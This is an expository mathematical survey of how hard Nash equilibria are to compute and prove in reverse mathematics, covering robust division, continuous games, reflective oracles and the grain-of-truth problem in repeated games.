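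With two players, finding an equilibrium can also require a division. In a version of matching pennies with different stakes, the first player wins a from the second if both show heads, b − a if both show tails, and nothing otherwise, where 0 ≤ a ≤ b. If b is positive, the second player shows tails with probability a/b in every equilibrium. If b is 0, any probability will do. Solving the game therefore amounts to *robust division*, which returns a/b if b > 0 and any number between 0 and 1 otherwise. No program can do this, because as long as it cannot tell a and b from 0, their quotient could be any number between 0 and 1.

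Pauly proved that finding equilibria in finite two-player games is exactly as hard as carrying out finitely many robust divisions side by side. This is strictly easier than finding a path through an infinite binary tree. Pauly (2010), in *How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?*, later strengthened the result by making the translations between the two problems computable, and also showed that finding equilibria is no easier in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

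Every finite game with computable payoffs still has a computable equilibrium, because each robust division has a computable answer, either a/b or, if b = 0, 0. A similar conclusion follows from logic. For a fixed number of players and actions, Nash's theorem can be stated using only sums, products and comparisons of real numbers. It is therefore a theorem of the theory of real closed fields, which axiomatizes the basic algebra of the real numbers. Yamazaki notes that RCA0 proves these axioms for the real numbers, so it also proves Nash's theorem for each fixed number of players and actions. However, no single program computes an equilibrium from the payoffs for all such games.

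Crook and Pauly extended the analysis to more than two players. Any such game can be solved by solving two two-player games in succession, where the second depends on the solution of the first. They suspect that one two-player game is enough but could not prove it. They also found several ways around the negative result:

- If the equilibrium is unique, a program can compute it from the payoffs.
- If a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, a program can compute that payoff, even if it cannot find an equilibrium. This applies to all zero-sum games.
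- A program can find an equilibrium if it may erase its output and start again finitely many times. The size of the game gives a bound on the number of restarts.
- A program that tosses coins can find an equilibrium with positive probability. It can either come with a known lower bound on its chance of success or recognize every wrong guess, but not both.

Crook and Pauly argue that computability matters more in game theory than in most of mathematics, because an equilibrium is supposed to result from the players' own deliberation. If each player can work out their part of the equilibrium, together they should be able to compute the whole. In finite games, players may be unable to do this only when payoffs are given as real numbers. An agent that stores its payoffs as fractions or finite decimals can compute an exact equilibrium.

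### Games with infinitely many actions

Exact payoffs are not enough if there are infinitely many actions. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to *continuous games*, in which players choose from compact spaces, such as all prices from 0 to 1, and payoffs vary continuously with the choices. A mixed strategy is then a probability measure on the space of actions.

In 2023, Peng, Peng and Yamazaki proved this theorem in ACA0 (*Mixed Nash Equilibria for Continuous Games and Reverse Mathematics*). They approximated the game by finite games, took an equilibrium of each, and chose a convergent subsequence of these equilibria. They also showed that the existence of such subsequences for probability measures is equivalent to ACA0, so their proof does not work in a weaker system. It remained open whether the theorem itself needs ACA0.

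In *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (November 2026), Peng and Peng showed that, over RCA0, the existence of mixed equilibria in continuous games is equivalent to WKL. Their proof describes a probability measure by the average values it gives to a countable list of simple functions. Each average lies in a known bounded interval. A list of numbers describes an equilibrium if it satisfies infinitely many conditions, each involving only finitely many of the numbers. Some conditions ensure that the list describes a probability measure, and each of the others ensures that no player gains by deviating to a particular action.

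Any finite set of these conditions involves only finitely many actions. Restricting the players to those actions gives a finite game, and an equilibrium of that game satisfies the conditions. WKL provides compactness, so some list of numbers satisfies all the conditions at once. As with Brouwer's theorem, a weaker axiom is enough because we look for any solution that is never ruled out, instead of the limit of a particular sequence.

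The existence of equilibria also implies WKL, even if we consider only one-player games. Given an infinite binary tree T, let the player choose an infinite sequence x of 0s and 1s. For each m, the player loses 2^−m if the first m entries of x are not in T. The payoff is 0 if x is a path through T, and −2^(1−k) if x first leaves T at length k.

The player can bring the penalty as close to 0 as desired by taking a long string in T and adding 0s. An equilibrium strategy must therefore have an expected penalty of exactly 0, so it gives no probability to any string outside the tree. To get a path from such a strategy, we start with the empty string, which has probability 1. At each step, we approximate the probabilities of the two extensions closely enough to find one whose probability is certainly positive, and move to it. Every string we visit has positive probability and is therefore in T.

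For example, let T be the tree of separating sequences, which has no computable path. No program can play this game perfectly, even though it has only one player and every payoff is easy to approximate. But a program that searches T for a string of length ten and continues it with 0s loses at most 2^−10, or about a thousandth.

Peng and Peng proved that the same equivalence holds even when the payoffs are smooth. Their games are symmetric and zero-sum, with two players who each choose a number in [0, 1], and the payoffs are everywhere-convergent power series with rational coefficients. The proof encodes a tree in the coefficients so that every equilibrium determines a path through the tree.

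The equivalence limits how hard an equilibrium can be to find. Peng and Peng use the low basis theorem to get a collection of low sets within which every continuous game has an equilibrium. Every computable continuous game therefore has a low equilibrium.

These results assume that the description of a game specifies enough about the action spaces. The 2023 paper shows why this matters with a sequence of finite games in which each player has at most two actions. If the description leaves open whether the second action exists, a complete list of the actions can reveal which programs halt, and the required strength rises to ACA0.

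### Approximate equilibria

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Peng and Peng show that RCA0 proves these exist in every continuous game with finitely many players. They replace each action space with a finite grid, fine enough that moving a player's action to the nearest grid point changes that player's payoff by at most ε/4. They then round the payoffs on the grid to rational numbers, with errors below ε/8. A program can search the resulting finite game for rational strategies from which no player can gain more than ε/4 by deviating, because it can check each candidate exactly. Undoing the rounding of the payoffs adds at most ε/4 to the possible gain, and allowing actions between the grid points adds at most another ε/4.

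WKL0 proves that the search for an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium succeeds, and by a conservation theorem, RCA0 proves it too. However, the strategies found for smaller and smaller ε need not converge to an exact equilibrium.

### Infinitely many players

Peng and Peng also study games with a countable infinity of players. In the simplest one, player i chooses a number x_i between 0 and 1 and receives r_i·x_i, where r_i is a fixed real number between −1 and 1. No player's choice affects another's payoff. Player i should choose 1 if r_i is positive and 0 if it is negative, and may choose anything if r_i is 0.

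Let A again be the set of programs that output 0 on their own number, and B the set of programs that output 1. We run each program on its own number, all in parallel, so that at most one result arrives at each step. If program i outputs 0 at step t, let r_i be 2^−(t+2), and if it outputs 1, let r_i be −2^−(t+2). If it never outputs either, r_i is 0. A program can compute these numbers to any precision, because if program i has produced no result by step t, r_i is within 2^−t of 0.

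In an equilibrium, player i's average choice is 1 if i is in A and 0 if i is in B. We get a sequence that separates A from B by approximating each average to within 1/8 and checking whether the approximation is above 1/2. No program computes such a sequence, so no program computes an equilibrium. The same construction works for any two disjoint sets that programs can list, which is enough to derive WKL.

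Each player has a trivial solution, either 0 or 1. Giving all the players correct instructions at once is harder, because it requires the sign of every nonzero r_i. If the r_i are given as exact rational numbers, a program can read off their signs. If they are nonzero real numbers, it can compute each one more and more precisely until the sign is clear. In both cases RCA0 proves that there is an equilibrium. WKL is needed only because some players may be indifferent and no program can recognize all of them.

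Approximate play avoids the problem even for arbitrary real r_i. Each player estimates r_i to within ε/2 and chooses 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. A wrong choice lowers a player's payoff by at most ε/2, and the same program can carry out this procedure for every player.

### Why one player is enough

In both the one-player game on a tree and the game with payoffs r_i·x_i, the strength of WKL comes from exact optimization, since a player must achieve the best possible payoff, not just come close to it. Neither game requires players to predict others who are predicting them, so the non-computability of equilibria does not depend on such circular reasoning.

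Adding other players to a finite game with real payoffs makes it harder to solve. A single player only has to choose the largest of finitely many numbers. Solving two-player games requires robust division, which Pauly proved is strictly harder. This extra difficulty is still strictly below that of WKL. In continuous games, a single player already needs the full strength of WKL, and adding any finite number of other players does not increase the strength needed.

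The same pattern appears in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Crook and Pauly cite proofs from the 1990s that some computable strategies for this game have no computable best response. Even a player who knows that the opponent will follow such a strategy cannot compute a best response to it.

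## Oracles that let agents predict themselves and each other

In matching pennies, a player who can predict the opponent always wins. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time, and each contains the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, program A runs program B, which runs A, and so on, so neither program ever chooses heads or tails.

Other methods of prediction fail too. If both programs always chose a definite side and predicted each other correctly, A would match B's choice and B would differ from A's, which is impossible. Access to the halting set, which lists the ordinary programs that stop, doesn't help, because a program with that access still can't, in general, predict another program that has it. Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

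In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced a device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. The device avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

### Random answers

The programs in question can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. We write O(M, p) for the probability that it answers 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every M and p:

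- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If M consults the oracle, M's output probabilities depend on O. The conditions therefore define a reflective oracle but don't show how to find one.

Suppose L is a program designed to contradict the oracle by querying O on (L, 1/2) and outputting the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, L would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so x would have to be 1. If x were greater than 1/2, L would output 0 with probability greater than 1/2, so x would have to be 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, because L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and neither condition applies. With a threshold of 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with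 probability 2/3.

Other programs can still find out how L behaves. They get a definite yes when they ask about L with a threshold of 0.49 and a definite no at 0.51. A program can determine the output probabilities of any program that always stops, to any precision, by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds.

The oracle's answers are less constrained if M may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lets the oracle answer in any way between these values. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) requires a single cut-off q, with the answer 1 below q and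 0 above it. The oracle then answers as if M output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q.

Filling in the missing probability lets a predictor belong to the class of programs it predicts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why this is unusual. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by averaging over all programs that might be generating it, with more weight on shorter programs. Its forecasts are not computable, so the predictor is not one of those programs. If the programs may consult an ordinary, deterministic oracle, they still cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for their class. With a reflective oracle, one of the programs that consult it is a best predictor for all of them.

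### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1. It has a program W(a) that simulates what happens if it takes action a, and a function u that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The simulated world may contain other agents that consult the oracle. Let E be a program that runs W(1) and W(0) and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

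and 0 otherwise. Taken over all the random events in the simulation, E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected value. The agent doesn't run E. It asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action. The answer can be random only if both actions are equally good.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability t by showing heads and 1 − t by showing tails, so this player's program E outputs 1 with probability (t − (1 − t) + 1)/2 = t. The second player wins if the coins differ, so the corresponding program outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. A reflective oracle therefore makes the first player show heads if t > 1/2 and tails if t < 1/2, and makes the second show tails if s > 1/2 and heads if s < 1/2. These conditions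 are consistent only when s = t = 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium. The simulations don't go on forever, because each simulated player queries the oracle once and stops.

The oracle's answers must be independent of one another, even when two players ask the same question. Otherwise, the second player could ask the first player's question and always do the opposite of what the first player does.

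Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. This holds for any number of players, and agents with more than two actions can compare those actions one pair at a time. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it.

The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two drivers must each pick a side of the road, and each cares only about picking the same side as the other. Some reflective oracles make both drive on the left, others make both drive on the right, and others make each driver toss a coin. If the drivers consulted different reflective oracles, one might drive on the left and the other on the right. The theorem avoids this by assuming that everyone shares a single oracle.

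### The proof from Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly to the oracle, because the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's output probability passes the threshold. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved a version for maps f that send each point x of a closed, bounded, convex region to a set f(x) of points in that region. If each f(x) is nonempty, closed and convex, and the graph of f is closed, then some point x belongs to its own set f(x). A closed graph means that if x_n converges to x, and points y_n in f(x_n) converge to y, then y is in f(x).

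For the program L, let x again be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let f(x) be the set of correct responses to L's resulting behavior. The only correct response is 1 if x < 1/2 and 0 if x > 1/2. At x = 1/2, every response from 0 to 1 is correct, so f(1/2) contains 1/2 and x = 1/2 is a fixed point. Without this interval of correct responses, f would jump from 1 to 0 and have no fixed point.

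To handle all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues use infinitely many unknowns. For each question there is an unknown query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. For each program there is an unknown eval(M), which stands for the probability that M outputs 1. A half-finished run counts as a program of its own, so each value of eval depends only on what happens in the next step:

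- If M stops with output 1 or 0, the new value of eval(M) is 1 or 0.
- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, the new value is eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin, the new value is the average of eval over the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.
- If M asks the oracle about (M′, p′), the new value is the same kind of average, with query(M′, p′) as the probability of the answer 1.

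The new value of query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

A fixed point satisfies all these rules at once. So, by induction on t, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within t steps. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then eval(M) > p and the oracle answers 1. The other condition follows in the same way.

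The proof treats eval as an unknown because a program's true output probability may not depend continuously on the oracle. For example, a program might repeat one question until the oracle answers 1, and then output 1. This program outputs 1 with certainty if the oracle has any positive probability of answering 1, but never stops if that probability is 0. The rules for eval allow any value when the program never stops, so the graph stays closed.

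Since there are infinitely many unknowns, the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952. The sets of allowed new values are nonempty, closed and convex. To check that the graph is closed, suppose a sequence of values of eval(M) converges to a number greater than p. From some point on, the values exceed p, so the corresponding values of query(M, p) are 1, and their limit is also 1.

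### The axiom of choice

Leike and colleagues write that this proof "is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice". It is non-constructive, since it gives no method for finding the fixed point, but the claim about choice applies at most to the general theorems that the proof cites.

Fan's theorem covers a very large class of spaces, including products of uncountably many intervals. Mathematicians usually show that such products are compact with Tychonoff's theorem, which in full generality is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Wyeth and colleagues use the theorem for this purpose when they extend the existence proof to programs with more than two possible outputs.

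The space of oracles is much smaller. It is a countable product of intervals, because there are only countably many programs and rational thresholds. To prove that this product is compact, suppose some open cover has no finite subcover. We cut the intervals in half one at a time, returning to each infinitely often. Each time, we keep the lower half if no finite part of the cover covers what would then remain of the product, and the upper half otherwise. The intervals shrink to a single point of the product. Some open set in the cover contains this point, so at some stage it contains everything that remains, which contradicts how we chose the halves. A fixed rule determines which half we keep, so the proof doesn't use the axiom of choice.

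The same is true of the fixed point. We can apply the finite-dimensional theorem to the first k unknowns, take the first rational approximation in a fixed list that is good enough, and use compactness to pass to a limit as k grows.

Even if we leave the proof as it is, the form of the theorem shows that choice isn't needed. A set of natural numbers can code all the oracle's probabilities, and the two conditions for being reflective quantify only over programs, thresholds and numbers of steps. Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem therefore applies to the statement "There is a reflective oracle", so any proof of it that uses choice can be turned into one in ZF.

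### A search that approximates an oracle

Leike and colleagues set out to replace the fixed-point argument with an explicit procedure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also announces a new existence proof of this kind. The procedure lists all questions as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and builds better and better finite approximations to an oracle. A *k-partial oracle* assigns to each of the first k questions a multiple of 2^−k between 0 and 1.

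We can test a program against such a table by running it for at most k steps. If the program sends the oracle a question outside the table, the run stops without output. If the question is in the table, the program receives each answer with slightly less than the probability the table gives it, and otherwise the run stops without output. For example, suppose k = 3 and the table gives the answer 1 a probability of 5/8 for some question. Subtracting a margin of 1/8 from the probability of each answer, the test returns 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. If the true probability is within 1/8 of the listed one, the test never overestimates how likely the program is to produce a given output.

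The original paper uses a margin of 2^−(k+1), which is too small because later tables can change an entry by 2^−(k+1), then by 2^−(k+2), and so on, for a total of almost 2^−k. Wyeth and colleagues use a margin of 2^−k, which makes the proof work.

A table is *k-partially reflective* if it meets the two conditions for the first k questions, with test runs in place of real ones. A program can check this, because each test run has at most k steps and can go in only finitely many ways. A table for k + 1 *extends* a table for k if the entries they share differ by at most 2^−(k+1).

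The search starts with a table for one question and repeatedly extends it to a larger partially reflective table, backtracking when no such extension exists. Each table has only finitely many possible extensions, so if the search can go on forever, it backtracks to each level only finitely often and eventually settles on an infinite sequence of tables whose entries converge. If a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p under the limiting oracle, it also does so in all sufficiently long test runs, so the entries for that question are eventually 1. The limit is therefore reflective. It is also limit computable, because the search's successive guesses converge to the oracle's values.

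To show that the search can go on forever, Leike and colleagues take a reflective oracle and round its probabilities to the nearest multiples of 2^−k. This gives a partially reflective table for every k, each extending the one before. The oracle's existence comes from the earlier theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, so although the search procedure is new and explicit, the proof that it works still depends on the fixed-point argument it was supposed to replace. If that argument did need the axiom of choice, this proof would too. Wyeth and colleagues also rely on the existence of a reflective oracle at the same step in their version.

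### A finite argument for the missing step

The search only needs a table for each finite k, and Brouwer's theorem in k dimensions is enough to provide one.

Fix k, and let the i-th question be about program M_i with threshold p_i. Let x = (x₁, …, x_k) be any list of answer probabilities for the first k questions. Let a_i(x) be the probability that M_i outputs 1 within k steps, given these answers, without asking any question outside the list. Only finitely many coin tosses and answers are involved, so a_i is a polynomial in x₁, …, x_k. Now replace each x_i by

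x_i + a_i(x) − p_i,

rounded up to 0 if it is negative and down to 1 if it is greater than 1. This is a continuous map from a k-dimensional cube to itself, so it has a fixed point. If a_i(x) > p_i at the fixed point, the map would increase x_i unless it was already 1, so x_i = 1. Similarly, if a_i(x) < p_i, then x_i = 0. Within the limits on steps and questions, x therefore behaves like a reflective oracle.

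For each j up to k, we get the j-th table by rounding the first j entries of x to the nearest multiples of 2^−j. If a test run with this table outputs 1 with probability greater than p_i, then a_i(x) > p_i, because test runs never overestimate. So x_i = 1, and the table also lists 1. Similarly, if a test run outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p_i, then a_i(x) < p_i, so x_i = 0 and the table lists 0. Each table also extends the one before it. Corresponding entries of tables j − 1 and j are within 2^−j and 2^−(j+1) of the original value, respectively, so they differ by at most 1.5 · 2^−j. Both are multiples of 2^−j, so they differ by at most 2^−j, which extension allows.

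So a sequence of k tables exists for every k. The search can go on forever, and its limit is a reflective oracle. This proof doesn't assume that such an oracle exists.

A result in the original paper would also work for the finite step. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite list of n questions about programs that ask only questions on the list, each asking at most B times. They turn the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, who have two actions each. The main player for the question about program M_i and probability p_i gets p_i for action 0, and for action 1 gets the probability that M_i outputs 1. Each main player has B copies, because a program may ask the same question several times and must get independent answers. For each question, another B players play a variant of matching pennies against the copies, which forces each copy to use the same probabilities as the main player.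 Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives an oracle that is reflective on the list. If the coins have rational probabilities, the payoffs are rational and a program can compute an equilibrium exactly. Oracles for programs with a fixed time limit can also be computable, as in *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*.

### The exact strength of reflective oracles

The sequences of tables form an infinite tree. Each table has finitely many possible extensions, which a program can list, so we can code the tree with 0s and 1s. Weak König's lemma then gives a path, and every path gives a reflective oracle. Since weak König's lemma also implies Brouwer's theorem, the whole existence proof works in WKL0.

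The low basis theorem gives a low path, and therefore a reflective oracle whose probabilities are computable from a low set. This is a stronger result than limit computability, because the halting set is limit computable but not low. A comment under the blog post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* mentions that low reflective oracles exist but gives no proof. The bound follows from the published lemmas about the search, once the finite argument replaces the borrowed step.

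Every reflective oracle has PA degree, so none is computable. This lower bound does not seem to be in print, but it has a short proof. For each n, let D_n be the program that runs program n on input n and outputs the result if it is 0 or 1. Then O(D_n, 1/2) is 1 if the result is 1, 0 if the result is 0, and can have any value otherwise. Given approximations to the oracle's probabilities, we compute O(D_n, 1/2) to within 1/4 and let h(n) be 0 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Then h(n) = 1 whenever program n outputs 0 on input n, and h(n) = 0 whenever it outputs 1. So h is one of the separating sequences that no program can compute, and any set that computes one has PA degree.

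The proof works even if the oracle only has to be right about programs that stop with probability 1, because D_n stops whenever the value of h(n) matters. The first definition that Fallenstein and colleagues give has this weaker requirement.

An agent that can only ask the oracle questions, without access to the underlying probabilities, can also produce a separating sequence. It asks about each D_n once and writes down the opposite of the answer. Random answers don't spoil the sequence, because they occur only where either value is acceptable. By contrast, a program that only tosses coins has probability 0 of producing a separating sequence.

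The same arguments show that, over RCA0, weak König's lemma is equivalent to the statement that for every set Z there is a reflective oracle for programs that can also query Z. We need Z because the lemma covers all infinite binary trees, including those that no program can compute. To derive the lemma from the oracles, we use programs like D_n to separate any two disjoint sets that a program with access to Z can list. This is enough because the existence of such separating sets is known to be equivalent to weak König's lemma.

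The programs D_n never consult the oracle, so the lower bound already applies to what Scott Aaronson calls the *consistent guessing problem*, which doesn't involve agents predicting each other. In this problem, we are given an ordinary program that outputs true, outputs false or never stops, and we must answer "true" or "false". Our answer must be right if the program stops, but can be either if it doesn't. Every solution to this problem has PA degree and can therefore compute a path through the tree of tables. So anything that can guess consistently about ordinary programs can also compute a reflective oracle, and circular prediction takes no more computing power than consistent guessing.

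This matches the result for games with infinitely many players, since a reflective oracle is in effect an equilibrium of such a game, with one player for each question.

### Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles

Conversely, the blog post *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) derives Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles. It starts from a theorem of William Lawvere (1969) that captures what many diagonal arguments have in common.

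Suppose f assigns to each element n of X a function f(n) from X to Y, and every function from X to Y of some suitable kind is f(i) for some i. Then every suitable map h from Y to itself has a fixed point. To find it, let g(n) = h(f(n)(n)). This function is f(i) for some i, so

f(i)(i) = g(i) = h(f(i)(i)),

and f(i)(i) is a fixed point of h. If Y is {0, 1}, the map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no such f can exist. This is why no program can run every 0–1-valued program that always stops and also always stop itself.

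If Y is the interval [0, 1], every continuous map h has a fixed point, so the argument no longer rules out such an f. Scott Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous f of this kind. The post answers a version of the question in which X is the set of natural numbers and the suitable functions are those that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. A program computes a function g if, on each input n, it always stops and outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise.

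A list of all programs includes some that may run forever, but the oracle makes it possible to convert any program M into one that stops with probability 1. The new program starts with the interval [0, 1]. It queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than the interval's midpoint, and it tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops. Otherwise, it repeats these steps with the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1, or the lower half if it was 0.

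For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the first answer is 0, and the new program outputs 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to the interval [0, 1/2]. The next answer is 1, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Continuing this way, it outputs 1 with total probability 0.3. If M may run forever, the conversion fills in the missing probability without lowering the probability of either output. The deterministic version of this ability is to extend every 0–1-valued program to one that is defined on all inputs. According to *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, this is another definition of PA degree.

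We now let f(i)(n) be the probability that the converted version of program i outputs 1 on input n. Every function that programs can compute with the oracle is then f(i) for some i. f is a kind of universal machine, as a commenter on the post pointed out, but it always stops, unlike an ordinary universal machine.

To prove Brouwer's theorem for a continuous map h from a cube to itself, the post encodes h in an ordinary oracle and takes a reflective oracle for programs that can also consult the ordinary one. Lawvere's argument, with one program for each coordinate, then gives a fixed point of h. The author calls this proof circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem.

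Reverse mathematics uses such circles to show that two statements have the same strength, but one step of this one has to change first. The post's encoding records whether h maps a given rectangle into a given interval, which may not be computable from h. We can instead use the standard code for a continuous function, from which a program can approximate the values of h. The argument then derives Brouwer's theorem, and with it weak König's lemma, from the existence of reflective oracles relative to any set. It also shows that every computable map of the square has a fixed point computable from any given reflective oracle, even if the map, like Baigger's, has no computable fixed point.

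### Why the oracle does not decide halting

A reflective oracle does not necessarily let an agent solve the halting problem. Let H be the program that runs a program P and outputs 1 if P stops. If P stops, O(H, 1/2) = 1. If P never stops, H has no output, and the oracle may answer either 0 or 1. An answer of 0 would therefore prove that P never stops, but an answer of 1 is possible whether or not P stops.

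This freedom is essential. If the definition required the answer 0 for every program that may run forever, asking the oracle about H would be enough to decide whether P stops.

Leike and colleagues prove that no other way of using the oracle works either. Suppose some program could decide halting with the help of any reflective oracle, giving the right answer with probability greater than 1/2. Asking the oracle about this program with threshold 1/2 would make the answers certain. Now let O be a limit computable reflective oracle. A program that uses O to decide halting can compute O's probabilities to any precision without asking O about them directly. Let T be the program that computes O(T, 1/2) to within 1/3 and outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T always stops with the same output, so O must answer the question about T with certainty. But T outputs the opposite of that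 answer, which is a contradiction.

The low oracle gives a shorter proof. If a program could decide halting by consulting this oracle, we could compute the program's output probabilities from the oracle's probabilities. We could then compute the halting set from a low set, which is impossible.

Some reflective oracles contain the halting set. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can give any answers about a program that never stops. We can therefore take a program that never stops on any input and let the oracle's answers about it on input n record whether program n stops. We can then build the rest of the oracle around these answers. So not every reflective oracle is limit computable, and the negative result applies only to methods that work with all reflective oracles.

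Every computable probability distribution over infinite sequences can be computed with every reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others can. None can, by an argument similar to the proof of the low basis theorem. Let ν be a distribution that no program can compute without an oracle. We start with the tree of tables and go through all programs that might compute ν from a path. Each program fails on some remaining path, either by never finishing or by giving a wrong value, and we keep only the paths on which it fails in that way. If it succeeded on all of them, we could compute ν without an oracle by exploring the tree until every branch of some length gives an answer, and using any of these answers. By compactness, at least one path remains after all the stages, and no program can compute ν from the reflective oracle it describes.

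## Agents that learn to play an equilibrium

Players who share a reflective oracle and know each other's programs can play an equilibrium from the first move. People usually don't know their opponents' strategies, and game theorists often argue that people reach equilibrium by learning from experience. The standard model is a game that the same players repeat forever. A strategy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, after every history of play. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. Players maximize their expected total payoff, in which later rounds count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each round counts for 90% as much as the one before.

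### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. Their beliefs are compatible if each prior gives positive probability, however small, to the other players' actual strategies, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. The players must know their own payoffs but need not know each other's.

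To see why a small probability is enough, suppose a player's prior gives weight w to the opponent's true strategy. The player's forecasts then give any sequence of the opponent's actions at least w times its true probability. Each bad forecast tends to lower the ratio of the forecast probability to the true one, so there cannot be too many bad forecasts. Define the error in each round as the largest gap between the forecast and true probabilities of any event. The squared errors then add up to at most ½ ln(1/w) on average. For w = 1/1000 this is about 3.5, so the player should expect at most about 345 rounds with an error above 0.1.

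A player who predicts the opponent accurately and maximizes expected payoff plays nearly a best response. The player may still be wrong about histories that never occur, for example by fearing a punishment that would not come. Kalai and Lehrer therefore compare actual play with an equilibrium in which strategies are adjusted to fit those untested beliefs.

Their theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires every event with positive probability in the actual game to have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that this condition is harmless in a game with finitely many rounds but demanding in an infinite one, where it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin every round, and the player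 considers all possible biases of the coin equally likely. The frequency of heads converges to exactly 1/2, which had prior probability 0, so the condition fails. But the player's forecasts for the next round still converge to 1/2, so accurate prediction does not always require absolute continuity.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a simple class of strategies with a grain of truth. In each round both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Let the "grim trigger" strategy g_t cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. Suppose each player is certain that the other uses one of these strategies and gives all of them positive probability. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect in every later round, so defecting is the best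 response. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. A best response is therefore always some g_t, to which the other player's prior gives positive probability. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Leike and colleagues note that this fails if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. A player who has defected may want to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

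### A computable opponent with no computable best response

The class of all computable strategies fails as a candidate because some computable strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best response. Knoblauch proved this for long-run average payoffs in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), and Zame and Nachbar proved it for discounted payoffs in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996).

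With long-run averages, we can build an example from two sets that no program can separate. Set A contains the programs that output 0 when run on their own numbers, and set B contains those that output 1. Suppose each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. The opponent starts by cooperating and treats rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, … as tests. It reads the player's action in round 2^n as a bit h(n), with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Meanwhile, it runs every program n on input n, a few more steps each round. If it finds that some program n outputs h(n), it defects forever. It also defects forever if the player defects in a round that is not a test.

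A player whose bits separate A from B, and who cooperates in all other rounds, never triggers the punishment. This player averages 3, because the tests are too rare to affect the average, and no other strategy does better. But a deterministic program's bits form a computable sequence, and no computable sequence can separate A from B. The opponent therefore eventually finds a mistake, and from then on the program gets at most 1 per round, so its average is at most 1.

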